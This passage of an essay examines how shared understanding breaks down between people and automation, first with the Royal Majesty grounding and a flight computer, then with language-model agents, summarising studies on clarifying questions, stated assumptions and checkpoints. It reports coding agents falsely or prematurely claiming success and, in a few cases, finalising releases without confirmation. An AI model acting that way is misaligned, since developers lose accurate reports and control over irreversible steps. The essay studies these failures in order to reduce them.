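A machine's silence is even weaker evidence than a person's. In the earlier example about the missing file, silence could justify only a little extra confidence, because some people who lacked the file would never ask for it. A machine that cannot ask is silent whether or not it has the information it needs, so its silence should add no confidence. If the pilot was 90% sure that the computer had kept the altitude limits, he should still have been 90% sure after ten uneventful minutes.

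The pilot lacks knowledge too, because he doesn't know that the limits are gone or that there is anything to ask about. In this direction nobody in the cockpit is Party A, because the computer has no beliefs about what the pilot knows. When he says nothing, it draws no conclusion and continues. If anyone held the mistaken belief, it was the designers, who may have thought that pilots would know the rule or notice the missing indications, but nobody could correct them because they were not in the cockpit.

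Conventional automation has the advantage of being more consistent than a human partner. Ben might forget about an allergy one night and remember it the next, but the flight computer deletes the limits every time, so a pilot who has learned this can allow for it. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily hand tasks to simple machines whose workings are easy to see, but are more reluctant to trust complex software. The Royal Majesty's officers had a different problem, because they already knew what SOL and DR meant. More teaching about the letters would not have helped unless it had also made the officers look for them.

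### The asymmetry, and whether "teamwork" is the right word

Klein and colleagues describe a "basic coordinative asymmetry" between people and machines. They wrote in 2004 that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the Basic Compact. At best, they thought, some future machines might take part as a young child does, interpreting language literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance, so people would have to compensate.

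One example is a web service that gives driving directions. It could offer the fastest route, the shortest, or one that avoided motorways, but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the driver already knows about the area and which landmarks he would recognise. The service can't work out what the driver doesn't know, so it can't help him as a considerate Party A would.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the asymmetry by having machines estimate a person's state, for example from physiological measurements, and adapt to it. Unlike the flight computer, which followed a fixed rule, such a machine changes its behavior. Klein and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to predict, and that its user may become reluctant to change their own habits while the machine is changing too.

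In the same year, the computer scientist William Clancey objected to calling any of this teamwork. In his view, machines pursue artificial goals and take no part in the wider activities that give people's work its meaning. He thought true collaboration needs a partner conscious enough to have its own project, rather than a job or a task. He preferred to call software agents "assistants".

Klein and colleagues sympathise with the objection and accept that human-machine interaction is very different from joint activity between people. They keep the terms because the ideas behind them may help developers build automation that surprises its users less. They don't want machines to copy people in every respect, and compare requiring this to insisting that aircraft flap their wings because birds do.

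This defends the vocabulary as a tool for designers, not as a description of machines, and it doesn't address how the word "team-mate" might affect users. A pilot who thinks of the computer as a team-mate may expect it to remember the altitude limits, because a team-mate would. "Assistant" isn't much safer, since people would expect a human assistant to remember them too. The breakdown can occur whether or not the machine counts as a team-mate, because the two steps in the table above that require a belief both belong to the person.

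### Observability and directability

In its statement of probable cause for the Royal Majesty, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first, followed by poor training and design. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that the usual search for "human error" is backwards. They say that many combinations of people and machines work only because the people adapt to "uncommunicative and uncooperative" equipment. The two pilots who recovered in time adapted in this way.

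Christoffersen and Woods want designers to give automation two properties from the beginning. *Observability* means users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process it controls. *Directability* means they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene.

The two cases fail differently. The Royal Majesty was easy to redirect, and the second officer switched from the autopilot to manual steering at once when the ship veered unexpectedly at 22:20. But he had no clear indication that the autopilot was following a false position. In the simulator, four pilots failed because of poor observability alone. Another twelve noticed but couldn't recover, and the figures don't show whether they noticed too late or needed too long to restore the limits. A clearer signal would help pilots notice sooner, and a quicker way to restore the limits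 would shorten the recovery.

The ship's case also shows that displaying a fact doesn't make it observable. SOL and DR were on the receiver's screen for 33 hours, and officers read numbers from that screen every hour, but nobody was looking for the letters. After the grounding, the crew noticed them immediately.

### What a machine would have to signal

Klein and colleagues say that, to avoid such surprises, automation should make its targets, changes and upcoming actions accessible to users, contrary to the advice that users should barely notice good automation. It should let users anticipate the consequences of a change before they make it, as a colleague would by pointing out the effects of departing from a plan. It should also show when it has finished or abandoned a task. The flight computer stopped applying the altitude limits without notice, much as a person may leave a joint activity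 without signaling it.

In the runway case, one line on the display would have covered all of this: "Altitude limits for 24L deleted. Restore them for 24R?" Step 3 would then no longer hold, because the designers would have given the machine a way to query the pilots.

Designers can't add such a line for every change, because pilots would soon stop reading them. Tambe's rule for his helicopter programs gives a rough test by comparing the harm of sending a message with the expected harm of leaving it out. Sixteen of the eighteen pilots failed to act in time, which suggests a probability of about 0.89 that a pilot needs the message. The message is then worth sending if breaking an altitude limit is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as the interruption.

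Automation usually relies on alarms instead of judgement about when to warn people, but a fixed threshold tends to trigger them too early, which makes them a nuisance, or too late. For example, an autopilot can silently compensate as ice builds up unevenly on the wings, until it reaches the limit of its authority and the crew suddenly has to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. A good co-pilot would have mentioned long before then that keeping the wings level was taking more effort.

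The NTSB recommended that ships have alarms that sound continuously until someone silences them, automatic comparison of independent position receivers, and an explicit code for dead reckoning in the data that receivers send. It also recommended that manufacturers and operators analyse in advance how each part of the system could fail. The NTSB's judgement that a continuous alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda is reasonable but untested.

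Silencing an alarm shows only that someone attended to it, which is the lowest rung of the joint action ladder. The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports without acting on them, and he could have done the same with an alarm. The Royal Majesty's crew had also found by trial and error that, during chopping, they had to change the autopilot's mode *before* acknowledging its alarm. If they acknowledged it first, the autopilot accepted the false position, so an officer could cause this unintentionally by acknowledging the alarm.

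Comparing receivers deals with the problem more directly because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a small sign, but it needs a sensible threshold. Near Bermuda, officers expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by up to a mile, so a 200-metre limit would have set off the alarm constantly. With a two-mile limit and a steady drift of half a knot, the alarm would have sounded within about six hours, even if Loran-C's error had hidden a mile of the drift, and the ship would still have been far out at sea.

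The runway study also shows that a test of any improved display should measure whether pilots recover in time, not only whether they notice the change. Of the 18 pilots Sarter and Woods tested, 14 noticed the change, but only two recovered before the aircraft broke the limits. The study covered a single weak signal, so it shows how much room there was for improvement but not how much a better display would have helped. Measuring that would require comparing pilots with and without the better display, in the same scenario and with the same deadline.

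## The breakdown between people and language-model agents

In the runway case, the flight computer's designers had given it no way to ask the pilot about the altitude limits. A *language model*, a program that learns to write from large amounts of text, can ask about anything it can put into words. An *agent* is software that lets such a model act as well as write, for example by editing files, running commands or searching the web.

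An agent can therefore ask for what it lacks, as a colleague could, so its failure to ask is again evidence that it has what it needs. But an agent writes fluently whether or not it does, and people normally take a fluent, relevant reply as a sign of understanding. An agent in the flight computer's place might drop the limits and confidently report that the descent is going well.

An agent can also be in either party's position in the breakdown. It is in Party B's position when it lacks some context but carries on anyway, and the user takes its progress as a sign that it understands. It is in Party A's position when it makes a choice that the user doesn't notice and carries on as though the user had seen it.

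Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything, but the four steps don't depend on the answer. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understands" only to describe the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. In the same limited sense, an agent assumes a claim if its next actions make sense only when the claim is true.

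### One request, two breakdowns

A single word can start both breakdowns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was asked for pagination, which means splitting a long list into parts. The developer wanted numbered pages to click through, but the agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader scrolls down. Both are reasonable readings of the word.

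The rest of this example is invented. Mara runs an online shop and asks an agent to add pagination to her list of orders. Her support staff refer each other by phone to "page 4, third from the top", so they need numbered pages. She explained this to the agent last week, but today's session doesn't include the text of that conversation.

| Step | The agent as Party B | The agent as Party A |
|---|---|---|
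| 1 | Mara believes the agent knows that her staff need numbered pages | The agent carries on as though Mara knows that the list now scrolls |
| 2 | The agent's input doesn't include the staff's needs, and nothing in the request shows that anything is missing | Mara doesn't know, and doesn't know that there was a choice to look out for |
| 3 | The agent doesn't ask. It builds the scrolling list, tests it and reports that pagination works | Mara doesn't ask. She writes, "Great, now do the same for invoices" |
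| 4 | Mara takes the passing tests and the report as confirmation | The agent treats her reply as approval and makes the invoices scroll too |

The agent's report is accurate, since the list does what the agent built it to do. The report may even have mentioned the scrolling in its ninth line, but Mara stopped reading after the first because she thought the agent knew what she wanted. Her mistake in the first breakdown therefore leaves her unaware of the scrolling in the second, and her "Great" gives the agent no reason to revisit that choice. They may both go on like this until someone in support looks for page 4.

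Mara could have found out by asking what staff will see at the bottom of the list, because the answer depends on the choice. But she had no more reason to ask than Ana had to ask Ben about his menu.

### How readily agents ask

Early measurements suggested that models rarely worked to establish common ground and tended to write as though it already existed. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues had models generate turns in conversations from existing collections and compared these with what people had said. The models' turns were 77.5% less likely to contain grounding acts, such as asking for clarification or acknowledging a remark.

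In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested how much guessing hurts performance by making short programming problems ambiguous. They removed the goal, removed a technical requirement, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the problems when it had the clarified version and 8.94% when it had to write code straight from the ambiguous one. Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are the hardest kind of ambiguity, because GPT-4o solved 6.71% of the problems with vague terms, 9.76% of those without a goal, and 10.37% of those missing a requirement. But these percentages fit 11, 16 and 17 successes out of 164, and differences that small could easily be chance.

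GPT-4o couldn't ask questions in that comparison, so the comparison doesn't show how often a model would silently assume missing requirements. In the main test, eleven agents could ask questions, and their instructions encouraged it. Their first replies raised 54% to 66% of the missing requirements, so even the best agent initially missed about a third. Over a longer exchange, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of them and CodeLlama-70B 39%.

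In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Mara's situation. They took long tasks from three existing collections, covering the use of online tools, office work in a simulated company, and repairs to real software. They removed one or two pieces of information from each set of instructions to make 285 incomplete versions. Then they ran agents on these to see whether the missing information mattered, because an agent can sometimes work it out.

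Agents could question a simulated user, another language model that had the full instructions. It answered only questions about the missing pieces and volunteered nothing, much like a Party A who waits to be asked. The table shows some of the results. Success means that at least one of three attempts succeeded, a lenient standard.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success when it couldn't ask | Success when it could |
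|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Online tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Online tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Software repairs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Software repairs | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the online-tool tasks when given full instructions. When the instructions were incomplete and a user was available to answer questions, it failed 22% of the tasks, so it either didn't ask or asked the wrong thing.

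GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the most, but it asked inefficiently. Another model classified the faults in each agent's questioning and found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. For the two Gemini models, the more common fault was asking too little, which occurred in 27% and 31% of such attempts. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions during the software repairs. Agents could infer the missing detail in about a third of these repairs, but in another third they had consistently failed without it.

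These differences affect what a user can learn from an agent's silence. Suppose he is 90% sure that the agent has everything it needs, and assume that agents never ask questions when they have it all. If GPT-5.2 asks nothing on an online-tool task, he can be 99.7% sure, but if Gemini 3 Flash asks nothing during a software repair, he should stay at 90%. The 99.7% figure is too high, because GPT-5.2 also asks when it doesn't need to. Few users will know how often their agent asks when it needs to, or when it doesn't.

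Pu and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash to compare ways of removing information. They report that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can be particularly hard on agents, which often make a confident wrong assumption. If the detail is missing altogether, an agent may notice and ask. Using a vague phrase deliberately recreates the second step of the breakdown, because the phrase hides the gap that would have prompted a question. Mara's agent missed a gap in the same way because of the word "pagination", and Veronica missed one because of "presentation".

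OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their models in these tests, which ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models may ask questions more often, or ask better ones. But a model's age doesn't reliably predict how it will behave, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash came out at about the same time and behaved in opposite ways.

### When partners can't see each other's work

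People who lose sight of a partner's work usually talk more to make up for it. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether this also happens when the partner is a language model. Forty people each worked by text chat with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. In each pair, the helper could see a target pattern of four tiles, which the worker had to reproduce from 24 similar-looking pieces. People played the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half the pairs, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress.

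Pairs with the snapshots more often reproduced the pattern exactly. Pairs without them wrote about as much, but their human helpers and model workers made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs. Neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles.

The breakdown occurs in both directions in the chats. When GPT-4.1 was the helper and had no snapshots, it would describe a piece, the person would reply "ok done", and the model would go on to the next piece, although "done" showed only that the person had placed something. When one worker asked, "is that right?", the model answered that it couldn't see the worker's progress and gave the next instruction. A human colleague would probably have asked the worker to describe the board.

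When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it mostly accepted what people told it. In one case, a person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, but it placed the same piece the wrong way round in the next puzzle and the person had to repeat the correction. Like Mara, he could reasonably have thought the matter was settled.

The model labelled each piece with a number from its own software. Some human helpers without snapshots adopted these numbers and wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This removed the ambiguity of descriptions such as "the striped one", but the helpers had to keep track of labels that meant nothing to them.

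The study is small, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and a newer model sorted the messages into categories such as clarifications and repairs. But the result about snapshots doesn't depend on that sorting. It suggests that seeing the work helped these pairs more than conversation did, partly because the model responded poorly when people tried to check.

Two agents can also fail to coordinate with no person involved. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, that each needed for private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages, and then both chose their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, neither scored. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and they played 720 games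 of four rounds.

The study included only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information. Pairs that could talk still found the best joint plan in only 33% of rounds when their goals conflicted most, and in 70% when their goals were fully compatible. Pairs that could not talk did so in 7.5% and about 40% of rounds, respectively.

Much of this gap has causes other than the fundamental common ground breakdown. Yao and colleagues found that agents stuck to early proposals and split resources equally when another division would have earned more. Partners can do both even when they know everything relevant. Yao and colleagues conclude that neither weak reasoning nor a shortage of exchanged information is enough to explain the gap.

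They also identify a failure closer to Mara's case, in which agents sometimes lost track of commitments from earlier messages. The partner then relies on an agreement that the other agent no longer follows. Such mistakes show up quickly in the game because both agents lose the round if they ask for too much. Pairs scored in 83% of the rounds that followed such a failure. Mara's agent gets no such signal, because a scrolling list works perfectly well.

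### Records that outlast their meaning

Mara could write down that her staff need page numbers, in a file the agent reads at the start of every session. This would fix the immediate cause of her trouble, but Lindley and colleagues argue that access to the same records doesn't give people and agents a shared basis for acting on them. Records can become outdated as the work changes.

Suppose that in June the support staff start finding orders by customer name and stop using page numbers. Mara knows this but doesn't think to update the file. The agent reads the old note and works to preserve page numbers that nobody uses. Mara believes the agent knows how the staff work, and the agent has no cue to ask because the note already gives an answer. This makes the second breakdown harder to notice than the first.

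Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which partners build a shared basis, act on it, drift apart and need to rebuild it. They use the term *consequential moments* to work out when partners need to rebuild. They based the account on earlier research, studies of a scientific team and a machine-learning team, and their own experience of working with agents. They haven't yet tested it. They also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files for agents raised running costs without generally improving success.

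### What coding sessions can't show

Tang and colleagues looked for failures in real work. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their exchanges with coding agents public, mostly between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched the sessions for episodes in which agent and developer were at odds, then checked its findings against the text, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

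The largest category, at 38% of episodes, is agents that broke an explicit instruction. These are mostly not the breakdown, because the agent had the instruction. Two other categories are closer to it:

- In 27%, the agent misread what the developer wanted. The researchers trace 44% of these to a gap in the request, as in the pagination case, which makes about 12% of all episodes.
- In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Such a claim can reassure a developer in the way that Dave's "yes" reassured Gary, except that Dave's was true.

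An episode can fall into more than one category. The researchers also couldn't tell the cause from the text in 27% of episodes.

Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. They acknowledge that this is a limit, and it means they miss a breakdown for as long as the developer is unaware of it. While Mara thinks her pages are numbered, her session contains a request, a report of success and the word "Great", so it looks successful. If she finds out and fixes the code herself, the session still contains no objection. If she finds out a week later and opens a new session with "Use numbered pages for orders", her correction may look like an ordinary new request. The 16,118 episodes are therefore only those that developers raised in the conversation, and Tang and colleagues can't estimate how many others there were.

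The study includes only problems that developers objected to, which affects other results too. Among problems that the researchers could see had ended, 91% ended after the developer pushed back and 3% after the agent corrected itself. The researchers conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. That may be right, but the results would look similar even if agents quietly fixed most of their own mistakes.

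Rates of surfaced problems are also difficult to compare. Problems surfaced about 0.13 times per developer message when people worked with an agent inside a code editor, and 0.05 times when they used one from the command line, where they tend to hand over bigger jobs. The command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes per message, or their users may have seen less of what the agents did. The rate also fell between February 2025 and April 2026, which could be because agents improved or because developers checked less closely. Over the same period, false or premature reports of success rose as a share of the problems that surfaced.

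To count the hidden cases, a researcher would have to ask developers what they think the finished code does and compare their answers with the code.

### What clarifying questions cost

The obvious remedy for an agent that silently makes assumptions is to have it ask questions, but questions interrupt people. Pu and colleagues tested what happens when agents take this into account. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked the attentive user 266 questions and the busy one 124. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the busy one. On average, each of the extra 142 questions therefore raised the score by less than half as much as each of the first 124.

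This suggests that the agent was fairly good at identifying which of its questions mattered. But telling an agent to ask more or less can affect only whether it raises the doubts it has. Mara's agent had no doubt about "pagination", so it would have asked about something else.

Asking about something else may even make things worse. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock, with what looked like an AI assistant. Each scenario had three parts, each with a fixed requirement. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had written all the assistant's answers beforehand, and two of the three that each person saw broke a requirement. For example, someone who needed the lock within a week and said he would install it himself might receive a self-installation plan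 that used a lock with a two-week delivery time.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood their requirements better and felt less need to double-check, but they didn't report trusting it more in general. They accepted 60% of flawed answers when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else.

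Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. A completed exchange may make a topic feel settled, or people may look less closely at an answer that visibly follows their own choice. Either would apply to Mara. If the agent had asked whether she wanted the newest orders first, and then put them first, she would have had one more reason to think it had understood the rest.

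The questions made people more likely to accept answers without making them much worse at telling good answers from bad. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and flawed answers was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. If people accept 39% of flawed answers without questions and 52% with them, questions reduce the number of flawed answers accepted only if they cut the number of flawed answers given by more than a quarter, since 0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75.

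In the tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate on the online-tool tasks fell from 53% to 22% when it could ask questions, a drop of far more than a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate on the software repairs didn't fall at all. These results are only a rough guide, because the two studies measure different kinds of failure and nobody actually had to use the smart lock. They suggest that an agent should ask a question when the answer will change its work, and that asking only to seem attentive does harm.

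### Stated assumptions and checkpoints

An agent can instead state its assumption and carry on: "I'll load more orders as the user scrolls. Tell me if you'd rather have numbered pages." Nobody has to wait, and the agent no longer relies on Mara having noticed its choice. This suits cases where the agent is Party A. It can also help when Mara is Party A, because she would learn that the agent didn't know about her staff.

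Stating assumptions works only if the agent recognizes that it is making one. An agent that takes "pagination" to mean infinite scroll, without considering another meaning, has no assumption to report. Mara must also read the statement, and a long job may involve hundreds of small decisions. If the agent lists them all, the important one will be as hard to find as the ninth line of its summary. The list also comes from the same kind of system that misreported its own work in 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected.

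Zheng and colleagues suggest an interface that marks which parts of an answer follow the user's choices, which requirements the system has checked, and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn that marking a topic only as "covered" could strengthen the false impression that it needs no more attention. They haven't tested the interface, and none of these studies compares agents that state their assumptions with agents that don't.

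A checkpoint is a planned stop at which the user looks at the work before the agent continues. It helps even when neither party suspects a problem. If Mara's agent always shows her one finished page before starting the next, she will see that the orders list has no numbers, and the agent won't go on to change the invoices.

The snapshots in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues worked in much this way, showing the board itself. They are the best evidence for checkpoints among these studies, though the experiment used only one older model. If Mara only read the agent's summary at a checkpoint, she would learn that "pagination works", which she already believes. To make the work observable to her, the checkpoint has to put the page on her screen.

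Checkpoints take up the user's time and reduce the benefit of leaving an agent to work alone. They also depend on people checking carefully, which they may do less after a few good results or a round of clarifying questions. Zheng and colleagues propose directing users to a particular requirement at each checkpoint, for example by asking them to compare a proposed schedule with their deadline. This might work, probably because it takes more effort than clicking "approve".

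Nobody will inspect everything, so it makes sense to put checkpoints before steps that are hard to undo. Tang and colleagues found only eleven episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, and in nine of them the damage went beyond the code to the wider project or outside systems. In most of the eleven the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation, so these weren't cases of missing context. But a checkpoint before a release would also catch an agent that had misunderstood the job, before Mara's customers or staff found the mistake.
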